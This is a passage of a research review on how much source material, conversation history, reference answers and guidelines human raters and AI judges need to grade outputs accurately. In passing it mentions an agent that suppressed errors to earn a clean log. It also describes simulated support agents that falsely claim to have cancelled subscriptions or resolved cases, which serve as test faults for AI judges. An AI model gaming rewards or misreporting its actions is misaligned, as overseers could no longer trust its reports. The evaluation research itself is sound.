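The 2020 paper tests that assumption. A bilingual co-author classified the errors in human and machine translations of 150 sentences, reading each translation within its article and without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced it. The human translations had errors in 81 sentences and the machine translations in 118. This supports the verdict raters reached on whole articles, though it rests on one person's reading. The counts also suggest that errors visible only in context are just part of the explanation. Errors in that category appeared in only 12 machine-translated sentences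 and 6 human-translated ones. Wrong words were far more common (85 machine, 51 human), and a bilingual rater can often spot those within the sentence. Reading the article may have helped raters understand the original and so weigh ordinary mistakes better.

Läubli and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second professional translation, which an editor had revised heavily for fluency. This time, showing raters whole articles did not lower their preference for the machine translation. Adequacy raters preferred it in 34.6% of judgments on sentences and 41.0% on articles, and their preference for the human translation of the articles was not statistically significant. The revised translation had lost content, with words needed for the meaning missing from 62 of the 150 sentences, compared with 34 for the machine translation. This result is compatible with the first, because more context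 can expose faults in either translation, but it shows that the effect of context depends on which translations are compared.

Other features of the original evaluation had also favoured the machine. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) had five people rank translations of sentences shown in their original order, with the neighbouring sentences visible. Because everyone had this context, the study cannot isolate its effect. The human translation ranked significantly higher than the machine translation when the text had originally been written in Chinese. About half the Microsoft test set, however, had been translated into Chinese from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, and the difference disappeared on that half.

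Expertise also mattered in Toral and colleagues' study. The two professional translators ranked the human translation significantly above the machine's, while the three bilingual language-technology researchers did not. Agreement (kappa) was 0.254 between the professionals and 0.130 among the researchers. All five had the same material, so the researchers seem to have made less use of it, although with so few people the gap could reflect individual habits.

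The 2020 article recommends that evaluators hire professional translators, show them whole documents, measure fluency as well as adequacy, avoid human translations heavily edited for fluency, and use texts originally written in the source language. WMT, the yearly conference that runs the field's largest evaluations, adopted the use of original texts and access to the document in 2019. That year, an English-to-Czech system that had beaten the human translation in 2018 lost to it. Because WMT made both changes at once, the reversal can't be attributed to context alone, but the 2019 results also compare scores by context. The human translation's lead in average standardised score was 11–22% when raters scored sentences without the document, 24% when they scored sentences with the document available, and 39% when they scored whole documents.

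These figures are for systems that translated one sentence at a time. A system that reads the whole article should make fewer errors like the WeChat one, but the figures are still useful as evidence about raters.

### Earlier turns of a conversation

Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, varied how much of a conversation raters could read. They took 40 dialogues in which one person asks for a film and another recommends one, and had crowd workers rate the same responses with zero, three or seven earlier messages visible. Three workers rated each response in each condition. To rate relevance, they said whether the recommended film fitted the user's request. To rate usefulness, they chose one of three grades and could also see the user's next message.

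Workers who saw no earlier messages rated more responses as relevant and more as useful. The paper attributes this to their having no evidence for marking a response down. If a user asks for something similar to an earlier suggestion, a worker who has not read that suggestion has to guess what it was, and the new recommendation usually looks reasonable. A model trained on such ratings would be rewarded for recommending films that only sound suitable, much as the software agent that suppressed errors was rewarded for a clean log.

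The study also tested three easily produced substitutes for the full conversation. One was the user's first request, found by a simple search for phrases such as "looking for". The other two were a summary and a one-sentence statement of what the user wanted, both written by GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. The table gives the kappa between workers in all six conditions.

| What workers saw besides the exchange itself | Relevance | Usefulness |
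|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4's summary | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4's statement of the user's wish | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Workers' agreement on relevance rose with each addition of earlier dialogue, while their agreement on usefulness rose and then fell. Siro and colleagues attribute the fall to conflicting signals. For example, the recommender might suggest a film the user had already mentioned, and the user might reply that they would watch it. A worker who sees the whole conversation has to decide whether the repetition or the user's positive reply matters more.

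Tiredness is a less likely cause, because the messages averaged 14 words, so seven of them come to only about 100 words. The fall could also be chance. With 40 items, the standard error of a kappa in this range is roughly 0.1 for one pair of raters, and averaging over three pairs reduces it only somewhat.

The usefulness labels changed much more than kappa shows. Workers who saw no earlier messages agreed with each other about as much as workers who saw seven did, but the two groups' labels matched only 15% of the time. Labels picked evenly at random from three grades would match 33% of the time. If each response has one correct grade, at least one group was wrong in 85% of cases. The study can't show which, because it has no ratings from the people who had asked for the films. The group with more context is more likely to be right about relevance, since whether a film fits a request depends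 on what the request was.

The first request worked well as a substitute because users in this dataset tend to keep the same preference, but it would mislead a rater if the user changed their mind. The paper also warns that high agreement on a label did not make it the most accurate. Labels given with the summary had a lower kappa but were more consistent with the other conditions.

GPT-4's texts helped less. Its summary raised agreement on relevance slightly, and its statement of what the user wanted did no better than showing nothing. Some workers complained that summaries left out the user's emotions. Fifteen summaries had already been discarded and regenerated because they omitted too many of the films, so without such checks a summary could easily give raters incomplete evidence.

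### Evidence that raters leave unread

Longer material is more work for raters. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025) asked 200 crowd workers to judge 120 public statements, mostly from American politics, on a six-level scale from blatantly false to true. Each statement came with a list of web pages found by a search engine. Half the workers could click to open the full pages, and the rest could open only summaries written by a small language model. Their task was similar to checking an AI output against documents.

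Individual workers matched the professional fact-checkers' level 31% of the time in both groups, compared with 17% for random guessing. The groups' average errors differed by only 0.03 of a level (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.11), so a large difference in either direction is unlikely. Workers with summaries agreed with each other significantly more, though they were no more accurate, and could complete about 15% more judgments in the same time.

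About 85% of workers in both groups opened just one page per statement, yet for most judgments workers said they had relied fully on the evidence. When someone is given ten pages and reads only one, any evidence they miss in the other nine was available but unused. The experiment had no group without evidence, so it does not show how much even the one page helped.

People can make good use of sources that are easy to reach. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants checked an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. Participants' most important consideration was the underlying evidence, whether or not the system gave an explanation. They also engaged more with sources when the evidence was presented beside the verdict than when it was linked, which is the usual practice.

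*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which summarises the same experiment, adds that participants often used the evidence to recognise persuasive but misleading explanations. Those who said they relied more on the system used the explanations more, and those who relied on it less used the evidence more. The experiment varied the explanations, the system's stated certainty and the correctness of its verdicts, so it tested the effect of context only indirectly. A direct test would have raters score the same model answers with and without the sources.

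### Raters who do not know what the user needed

Sometimes the rater doesn't know who is asking. An answer to "Is coffee good for you?" that praises antioxidants may suit one user but be bad advice for another with high blood pressure. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when graders learn more about the user. Language models wrote an average of about nine follow-up questions for each request and chose a plausible answer to each question. Graders then compared two responses when nobody had this added context, when only the graders had it, or when both the graders and the responding models had it.

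Three people judged each of 100 examples for three pairs of models in each setting. Agreement, measured as the share of judgments that matched the majority, was higher than in the setting without context in all six comparisons, by 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points, but only one increase was statistically significant. For AI judges, all six increases were significant, at 2.7 to 10.9 points. The AI judges evaluated many more examples, from 1,881 requests in all, so smaller differences could reach significance.

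The human agreement figures, between 66% and 76%, are inflated because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. Three people choosing at random between two responses would average 75%, or 63% if ties were an equally likely third choice. Five AI judges choosing at random between two responses would average only 69%, so the human and machine percentages are not directly comparable. The raters may have agreed little more than they would by chance.

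The added context also came with a checklist. Before giving an overall preference, people had to mark whether each response satisfied each of the user's answers, and the AI judges' instructions told them to choose the response that satisfied more. Agreement could rise because graders had a more specific question to answer, even if knowing more about the user had not improved their judgment. Both people and AI judges gave fewer reasons based on style and more based on content, a change of 5 to 7 percentage points, but the checklist could have caused that too.

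It is unknown whether the new verdicts were more accurate, because the users in the experiment were invented and no real person could say which response had served them better.

### Which problem an AI judge might escape

Human raters in these experiments either lacked information or had more of it than they would read. Missing information also limits an AI judge. The judge may have learned in training that Zhang Binbin is a woman, but not what a particular user said three messages earlier.

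AI judges are more promising for the second problem. An AI judge does not get bored or earn less per hour by reading more, and a program can put all ten web pages directly into its input, so the judge doesn't have to open them itself. Long inputs still cost money and take computing time, and the judge may overlook the relevant sentence.

Some disagreements had neither of these causes. Workers who read the whole film conversation still had to decide whether a repeated suggestion was useful, and translators had to decide which errors mattered most. An AI judge would also need a rule for such questions.

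Malaviya and colleagues' results suggest that human raters and AI judges may apply added context differently. When only the graders received the context, the AI judges' preferred model changed in all three model pairs, while the human raters' preferred model changed in none. The AI judges' tie rate fell from 6–8% to below 1%, but the human raters' tie rate rose in two of the three pairs. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people call a tie when both responses fit the user well enough, while AI judges rely on explicit checks and so magnify small differences. The AI judges used the context more consistently, but a judge that counts satisfied requirements can still pick the worse answer if one unmet requirement matters more than the rest.

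## Experiments that hide the source from an AI judge or show it

Unlike a human rater, an AI judge has no memory of earlier calls, so an experimenter can give it the same item with and without the source and compare the verdicts.

*FActScore* (2023) includes an early experiment of this kind. Language models wrote short biographies, and annotators split them into single facts and checked each one against Wikipedia. An AI judge then received each fact followed by the question "True or False?", either alone or with passages that a search program had found in Wikipedia. In biographies by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, the annotators found support for 42.5% of the facts. ChatGPT, acting as the judge, estimated this share at 82.1% without passages and 47.6% with them. Without passages, it also ranked the most accurate of three systems last.

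Totals like these can mislead, as the results for a smaller judge show. Without passages, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama estimated the figure for the same biographies at 49.6%, which is 7.1 points too high. With passages, its estimate was 14.1 points too high. Random guessing would have come closer than that, at 50%, or 7.5 points too high. A total can be nearly right because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel, so a fair test has to compare verdicts item by item.

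### One judge, two inputs

Kumar and colleagues, who hid the passages in the second-floor case, compared blind and informed judges item by item on six public datasets. The two judges' prompts differed only in the block that held the source, and both listed the kinds of defect to look for. The main judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read every item three times. The researchers counted a free-text complaint if it came up in any of the three readings, but used the majority result when the judge returned a label.

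| Dataset | What the judge grades | What the blind judge lacks | What decides the correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Answers, business descriptions, summaries | The supplied passages | Annotators' marks on the text |
| LLM-AggreFact | Single claims from 11 collections | The source document | Human labels |
| FRANK | News summaries | The article | A human label for each sentence |
| HaluEval | Answers, dialogue replies, summaries | The supporting knowledge | Pairs of one correct and one false output |
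| WMT-MQM | Translations in three language pairs | The original sentence | Professionals' error marks |
| IFEval | Responses to detailed instructions | The instruction | A program that checks each constraint |

The blind judge also received the question or the earlier dialogue on HaluEval, and on IFEval it received a list of constraint types instead of the instruction.

To test whether the source made a difference, Kumar and colleagues used McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which the two verdicts differ. In 400 RAGTruth answers with 562 marked errors, the informed judge found 173 errors that the blind judge missed, and the blind judge found 25 that the informed judge missed. If the source had no effect, those 198 disagreements should split about evenly.

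The counts depend on deciding which complaint refers to which marked error. A small language model decided this, and by its matching, the judge found 65% of the errors without the source and 91% with it. Kumar and colleagues also tried a rule that gives credit whenever the judge's quotation overlaps a marked stretch of text. By that rule, the judge found 95% without the source and 92% with it. But a judge that quotes most of an answer will overlap nearly every error in it, whether or not it has identified any of them, so the rule overstates how well the judge does without the source. The size of the benefit from the source still depends on the language model's decisions. Two other sets of results avoid this problem because they use either human labels on single claims or RAGTruth's published scoring method.

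### Access compared with capability

The researchers took 100 labelled claims from each of LLM-AggreFact's 11 collections and asked three AI judges whether the source document supported each claim. The judges were Gemini and two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The worst judge with the document therefore beat the best judge without it by almost 0.19. Without the document, the choice of judge changed accuracy by at most 0.022, although Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini.

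Showing the document helped in all 11 collections. Gemini's false alarms on supported claims fell from 43% to 15%, and its balanced accuracy rose from 0.575 to 0.795. These figures imply that it caught about 58% of the unsupported claims without the document and 74% with it.

RAGTruth's method compares the text that the judge quotes with the text that annotators marked, character by character. Recall R is the share of marked text that the judge quotes, and precision P is the share of quoted text that annotators had marked. F1 combines them:

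F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Without the passages, Opus had a recall of 0.746 but an F1 of 0.217, which implies a precision of about 0.13, so most of what it quoted was incorrect.

The table gives F1 for 300 answers, 50 of which have no errors, and the share of marked errors that each judge found, as measured by the language-model matcher.

| Judge | F1, blind | F1, informed | Errors found, blind | Errors found, informed |
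|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 | 61% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 | 61% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 | 79% | 97% |

The strongest judge without the passages had a lower F1 than the weakest judge with them. Opus's F1 was 0.14 above Gemini's when both had the passages but only 0.02 above it when neither did, so on this dataset a more capable judge helped more when it could see the evidence. Without the passages, Opus also found many more errors than the other judges. It may know more of the relevant facts, but it may also have found more errors by flagging a lot of text, since the judges without the passages flagged 73–80% of the text in error-free answers.

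Three judges are too few to show how much capability can improve blind judging. Kumar and colleagues describe the flat blind scores as a plateau over a narrow range, and dropped a fourth judge because of its cost. Wider knowledge might still help a blind judge with public facts, though not with private documents.

Another way to judge an answer without its source is to check whether it contradicts itself. Adding a contradiction detector to the blind judge cut false alarms on RAGTruth from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but the share of errors found also fell, from 65% to 30%. An answer can contradict its source without contradicting itself, as the second-floor reply did.

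### Why some blind judges accuse and others approve

On FRANK's news summaries, the AI judge flagged 93% of the faulty sentences and 80% of the correct ones when it worked without the source article. With the article, it flagged 84% of the faulty sentences and 31% of the correct ones. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.565 to 0.769, even though the judge found slightly fewer errors, because it wrongly flagged far fewer correct sentences.

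Siro and colleagues' workers erred in the opposite direction, accepting more film recommendations when they could not read the earlier messages. ChatGPT was also too lenient without Wikipedia. Both patterns are consistent with the theory, in which missing evidence makes errors unavoidable but other features of the task determine whether they are false alarms or misses.

The instruction is probably one such feature. The film workers said whether a film fitted a request, and ChatGPT answered "True or False?". Kumar and colleagues' prompt named kinds of defect and asked the judge to find any it could, which invites complaints. Counting a complaint from any of three readings raises the total further. If a judge flags a correct sentence 42% of the time and its readings are independent, at least one of three readings will flag it 80% of the time, since 1 − 0.58³ ≈ 0.80. Repeated readings by the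 same judge tend to agree, so the true rate for a single reading on FRANK was probably between 42% and 80%.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five language models whether programs met a written requirement, using a correct and a faulty program for each of more than 700 tasks. The models always had the requirement and the code, but the instructions varied. One prompt asked only for yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and, if the answer was no, a corrected program. The models rejected more correct programs under the more detailed prompts, so instructions alone can raise false alarms.

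The content of the missing material also matters. If it includes a requirement, a judge that can't see it has no reason to object when an output breaks it. On IFEval, the blind judge found 37.5% of the broken constraints, compared with 77.9% when it could read the instruction. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports a similar result for Thai bar-exam essays. When three AI judges graded the essays without the official grading regulation, the average score from one of them, GPT-5.4 Pro, rose by 0.87. The three judges also agreed less, with an agreement coefficient of 0.57 instead of 0.77. These figures do not show which grades were right.

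If the missing material supports a statement, the judge may mistake that correct statement for an invention. For example, a summary sentence with an unfamiliar name and figure looks doubtful until the judge reads the article. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that missing context led judges both to approve wrong functions and to reject correct ones. Of the wrong approvals examined, 32% occurred because the judges did not know the surrounding code and so missed that a function had to use certain existing objects. Less often, judges rejected correct functions for using code elements that they could not see.

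A judge without the source can also rely on its own beliefs. On HaluEval's questions, Gemini flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question but not the supporting knowledge, 20% when it saw only the answer, and 15% when it saw both the question and the knowledge. Balanced accuracy was 0.645, 0.790 and 0.852 respectively. Kumar and colleagues had predicted that removing the question would make a judge without the knowledge perform worse. They suggest that the question led the judge to settle on its own answer and reject others, but the prompts with and without the question also differed in wording, so the cause is uncertain.

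A score of 0.790 from the answer alone is surprisingly high. A judge can rarely tell whether an answer such as a name or a date is true just by reading it, so the false answers in this dataset probably differ from the correct ones in style or plausibility. On RAGTruth, where the answers are longer, adding the question raised or lowered the blind judges' F1 by at most 0.02.

### Wrong, diluted and shortened sources

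Kumar and colleagues tested whether more text helps a judge simply by making it read more carefully. They replaced the source of each RAGTruth answer with another item's source of similar length. With the wrong source, the judge found 76% of the marked errors, up from 61% with no source, but its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the true source, it found 92% of the errors and raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer. The irrelevant text made the judge flag more text overall, and some of the extra flags happened to fall on real errors.

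Kumar and colleagues conclude that a judge should see either the system's own evidence or none. They also say that a wrong source does not help a judge find more errors, but in their own results it did. The rise in false alarms supports their advice better, although they measured false alarms on 100 error-free answers for the judge that saw no source and on only 50 for the other judges.

Irrelevant text did much less harm when the true source was also present. When the source came with two unrelated documents, the judge found 90% of the errors, and with ten it found 87%. The judge kept about 85% of the gain from the source, which suggests it could usually find the right document among eleven.

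Another experiment gave the judge five versions of the source for 166 RAGTruth answers. The judge also saw the question and a list of requirements, which is one reason it raised false alarms less often here than in the experiment with wrong sources.

| Version of the source | Errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| The three sentences nearest each claim | 90.8% | 3.73 |
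| Everything except those sentences | 87.0% | Nearly three times as many as with the full source |
| Numbered sentences, with a citation for each complaint | 92.2% | 2.88 |
| A graph of claims and evidence, written out as text | 97.9% | 18.39 |

The nearest sentences made up about 11% of the source and preserved 98% of the recall. Kumar and colleagues infer that about a tenth of the source provides almost all of its value to the judge. The third row complicates this inference, because the judge still found 87% of the errors without those sentences. They mostly helped the judge accept correct claims. A judge can object to a claim because it finds no support in the prompt, even if support exists elsewhere.

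Requiring a citation has the opposite effect, since the judge has to point to a sentence before reporting an error. The requirement cut false alarms by 14%, less than the cut of at least 25% that Kumar and colleagues had predicted, and the judge still found almost as many errors.

To separate the source's effect from that of the other inputs, they also ran the language-model judge with every combination of question, source and list of requirements. They then averaged the effect of adding each input over all possible orders (its Shapley value). The source raised recall by 0.322. The requirements removed 3.59 false alarms per error-free answer, and the question improved neither figure. This division is useful for designing a judge, but the researchers arrived at it after a broader prediction had failed. That prediction included a fourth input, a program that checks claims against evidence.

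### When the source hardly helps

In some tests, giving the judge the source barely improved its accuracy. On HaluEval's dialogues, adding the supporting knowledge raised balanced accuracy from 0.614 to 0.639. On its summaries of long documents, adding the document raised balanced accuracy from 0.689 to 0.700. The confidence interval for each gain includes zero.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge could not use such a long source, but two of their attempts to fix this failed. When they gave the judge only the five most relevant passages of the long documents, balanced accuracy went from 0.692 to 0.680, a difference that could be due to chance. When they had the judge restate the source before grading, balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665, although most of the restatements were faithful. Length may still contribute, because a search for relevant passages can miss the one that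 matters. The judge may also have had trouble comparing a loose paraphrase with the original.

Showing the source sometimes made AI judges of translation perform worse. For translations from English into German and Russian, showing Gemini the English sentence lowered the share of marked errors it found by 7 and 11 percentage points, respectively. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the source led Gemini to focus on the transfer of meaning in a language it handles less well than English. *Lost in the Source Language* (2024) had already found that the source sometimes hurt AI judges' performance, even after fine-tuning. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) cites a later experiment in which AI judges had the source but often failed to use it when nothing else could show which translation was better.

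AI judges have a similar weakness when they assess answers about images. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) asked six models to choose the better of two answers to a question about an image, and compared their choices with people's preferences. On one benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with people 65.5% of the time without the image and 66.5% with it. Across both benchmarks and all six judges, the change in agreement when the image was shown ranged from a drop of 1 percentage point to a rise of 4.

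A blind judge could do fairly well on the first benchmark because people usually preferred the more informative answer, which a judge can recognise from the text. The judges' accuracy was 41 to 59 points lower when the more informative answer was wrong. One question asked for the name of a park, and the judge chose an answer that gave a name over one that correctly said the image did not show it. When the researchers asked the same model the question directly, it answered that the name could not be determined. The model could read the image but did not rely on it when comparing answers, so giving it the image was not enough to make it an informed judge.

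These cases fit a broader pattern in Kumar and colleagues' data. Before scoring the judges, they sorted 49 kinds of error by how much of the evidence for each lay outside the output. Showing the source raised recall by an average of 21 points for errors whose evidence lay entirely outside the output, but lowered it by an average of 10 points for errors visible in the output alone. The rank correlation between the share of evidence outside the output and the gain in recall was 0.646, but it falls to 0.578 without the two translation directions, below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set.

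### How strong the evidence is

The three researchers who ran the blind-judge experiments all work at a company called Hosho. They wrote down 83 predictions with numerical thresholds, counting each part of a prediction separately, and tested 81. Of these, 32 met their threshold and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of the predictions that used the theory to measure single items, such as how much a source should help with a given question, failed.

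The researchers' predictions about the main contrasts were more accurate. They predicted that no blind judge on LLM-AggreFact would score above 0.65 and that every informed judge would score at least 0.75, and both predictions held. However, nobody outside the company can confirm when they made these predictions, because they recorded them in a private repository without an independent timestamp. The researchers acknowledge this, and also say they had already seen FRANK results for the judge with and without the article when they wrote their FRANK predictions. The large fall in false alarms on FRANK therefore doesn't count as a successful forecast, and a second team still has to reproduce it.

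No person checked which complaints the language-model matcher had credited, but the researchers ran two automated checks. When they paired complaints with marked errors from other items, the matcher accepted 3 of 300 pairs on RAGTruth and none of 298 on FRANK. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with at least 92% of the matcher's decisions on RAGTruth but was much stricter on FRANK, for both blind and informed judges. These results make it unlikely that matching errors produced the gain on RAGTruth, but two language models can make the same mistake.

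The human labels are also imperfect. Annotators can miss errors or look only for a narrower kind, and a judge's complaint about anything they left unmarked counts as a false alarm. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 apparent false alarms by judges that checked answers against a source. In 22 cases the judge had found a real error other than the one the label referred to, in two the label was mistaken, and one was unclear. Incomplete or mistaken labels could therefore explain some of an informed judge's false alarms, but they could hardly explain why blind judges flagged three quarters of the text in answers that annotators had passed.

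The evidence that access to the source matters more than the choice of judge is therefore strongest for LLM-AggreFact, where labels decide the score directly. That evidence covers three judges and short claims. The results for shortened and numbered sources come from one run of one judge on 166 answers, and they need repeating before anyone relies on the exact figures. Other researchers can repeat them because the datasets are public, but they have to ask the company for the prompts.

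### An independent test on an agent's work

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested a similar question at Utrecht University with a simulated customer-support desk. A scripted agent handled requests correctly, and a program then inserted faults into copies of these runs, one fault per copy. This gave 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones with known labels. In 200 of the faulty runs, the agent's final reply stayed the same. For example, the agent might issue a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible, then send the usual confirmation.

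The main judge was Qwen 2.5, an open model with 14 billion parameters. When it saw only the request and the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the type. It flagged the correct originals just as often, so it had detected none of the faults. Mohammadi calls the difference between the two rates paired discrimination. It was zero here, as it has to be when the judge's input is identical in both cases. When the same prompt was run on a newer version of the software that serves the model, the judge flagged between 20% and 26%, and the difference was still zero.

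Kumar and colleagues changed the evidence but kept the instruction fixed. Mohammadi posted his predictions to the project's code repository, then varied both the evidence and the instruction. The table gives paired discrimination on the hidden faults, where 1 means the judge flagged every faulty run and none of the originals.

| What the judge saw | What the prompt asked | Paired discrimination |
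|---|---|---|
| The reply only | Judge the reply | 0 |
| The reply only | Check each step | About 0 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0.69 |
| Every step | Check each step | 1.00 |

The judge needed to see the steps, and the instruction determined how fully it used them. When it could not see the steps, asking it to check them did not measurably change its false alarms. This counts against the idea that any instruction to look for faults makes a blind judge accuse more, although both versions of the prompt asked for a verdict on a single reply or run, not a list of defects.

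Seeing every step did not make the judge thorough. In 50 runs, the agent followed every step correctly but then added an invented promise to its reply, such as saying it had cancelled a subscription when the record showed no cancellation. The judge that saw every step and was told to check them caught all 8 cases of one wording of the promise, but only 1 of the 42 cases that used the other three wordings. A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, also saw every step but flagged 397 of all 400 runs, whether or not they were correct.

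Mohammadi also let Qwen 2.5 run the support desk itself for 60 requests. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The judge that saw only the reply flagged 11 of the 13, along with 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed. The judge that saw and checked every step flagged 6 of the 13 and only 4 of the 47. The sample is small, the checker cannot detect two of the fault types, and the same model acted as agent and judge. Still, the judge with the full record flagged fewer runs overall and was no better at finding these faults. In all seven faulty runs that it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then replied as though it had resolved the case.

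## Experiments that give the grader a reference answer or guidelines

A grader can have all the evidence and still be unable to work out the right answer. Suppose Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start and owes $9,000 in March 2024 and another $9,000 in March 2025. What expense belongs in her 2023 accounts under the simplified accounting rules for low-value leases? The payments total $21,000, or $10,500 a year, and the lease covers nine months of 2023, so the expense is $7,875. A grader who skips the calculation could easily accept $3,000, the amount she paid that year, but one who has the correct figure only needs to notice that the two numbers differ.

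*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) uses this question to test AI judges, and the reference answer includes $7,875. The question already determines the answer, so the reference adds no evidence. But the grader no longer has to solve the problem, so one that could not have solved it may still grade responses correctly.

The second-floor reply differs because, without a reference answer, a grader would need the passages to check it. A reference answer of $100 to $300 per square foot would also have shown that the reply was wrong. But a grader could not use that reference to judge whether another reply was right to mention $400 or $500, since two sets of passages could both fit the reference and differ on the higher figure. By the sufficiency condition, a reference can replace the source only if it determines the verdict on every answer the model might give.

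Lianmin Zheng and co-authors used references in their 2023 work on MT-Bench. The benchmark's standard procedure gives the judge a reference answer written by GPT-4 for mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 references and found that 15 had a wrong answer or reached the right one by invalid reasoning.

### Judges that cannot answer the question themselves

Krumdick and colleagues tested how much a judge's verdicts depend on its own ability to answer the questions. Analysts at a financial services company wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each, and the researchers added the 40 MT-Bench questions with corrected references. Six language models answered all 200 questions. Three people marked each response as correct, incorrect or unsure, and the researchers dropped the 14% of responses without a clear verdict.

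Five of the six models then acted as judges. In one task, a judge saw a correct and an incorrect response to the same question and had to pick the correct one. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its choice changed. The judges had also answered the questions themselves, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the experts.

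| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
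| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Right | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge agreed with the experts much less on questions the judge itself had answered wrongly. Human-written references removed most of that difference and made a small judge competitive with a larger one. When judges marked single responses as correct or incorrect, Qwen 2.5 7B with human-written references reached a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o without references.

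Asking a judge to write its own reference answer first usually raised agreement on questions it could answer, perhaps because it no longer had to solve the problem while grading. It did not help on questions the judge could not answer. A judge with a wrong reference will tend to accept responses that repeat its mistake and reject correct ones.

The researchers also tried faulty references on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Across the five judges, the average kappa for marking single responses was 0.69 with the human-written reference and 0.46 with no reference. A reference from an unrelated question gave 0.50, so the judges seem to have ignored it. A reference edited to contain a plausible mistake was worse than none, lowering kappa to 0.21, mostly because judges then rejected correct responses.

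A correct reference can also come from a model. When the references were GPT-4o's own answers, which people had confirmed were right, the average kappa was 0.61, not clearly different from 0.69 given the margins of error. Checking an answer usually takes less time than writing one, so this could greatly reduce the work of producing references.

The study probably overstates the benefit of references, because the experts graded the responses using the same references that the judges were given. The experts also had to treat each reference as correct, even if they noticed an error in it. This matters less because people had verified the references, and it cannot explain why judges without a reference did so much worse on questions they had answered wrongly themselves.

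*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reported that models given a reference answer could grade responses accurately even when they had failed to answer the question themselves.

### Guidelines and how the researchers made them

A reference answer is one kind of privileged information. In *Graders Should Cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) also tested other kinds, including descriptions of images and guidelines on what makes a response good. The judges in the first two of their three tests were Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

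They first used RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts with two responses each, and counted how often a judge picked the response that people had preferred. The extra material in this test was guidelines, with no reference answers. The last column is the unweighted average of the four categories.

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.3% | 80.6% | 87.5% | 92.0% | 88.1% |
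| The same, with guidelines | 96.6% | 89.7% | 94.7% | 96.8% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 92.2% | 63.5% | 87.7% | 85.1% | 82.1% |
| The same, with guidelines | 95.0% | 77.2% | 90.2% | 89.6% | 88.0% |

Flash with guidelines did about as well as Pro without them. When Pro also had guidelines, it came within a point of the best model on the public leaderboard, which had been trained specially for the task. How much these gains mean depends on where the guidelines came from.

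For Chat and Safety, Zhou and colleagues took 20 rated responses from each of ten subsets of the benchmark and had Gemini 1.5 Pro turn them into guidelines. The judges then used these guidelines on every prompt in the same subset. The guidelines can pass on the labelling habits of that subset's raters. Under the guideline for requests that only sound dangerous, judges should prefer a response that recognises the harmless meaning, which is good advice but also describes what the subset tests.

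For Chat Hard and Reasoning, the researchers wrote one guideline by hand. These two categories accounted for about 55% of Pro's overall gain, so distilled ratings cannot explain most of it. But a researcher who knows that a category contains prompts designed to fool graders can write a rule that suits it unusually well. The results show that judges can apply a stated rule. To show that the rules work more widely, the researchers would have had to test them on prompts they had not used when writing the rules.

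### People and AI judges with the same help

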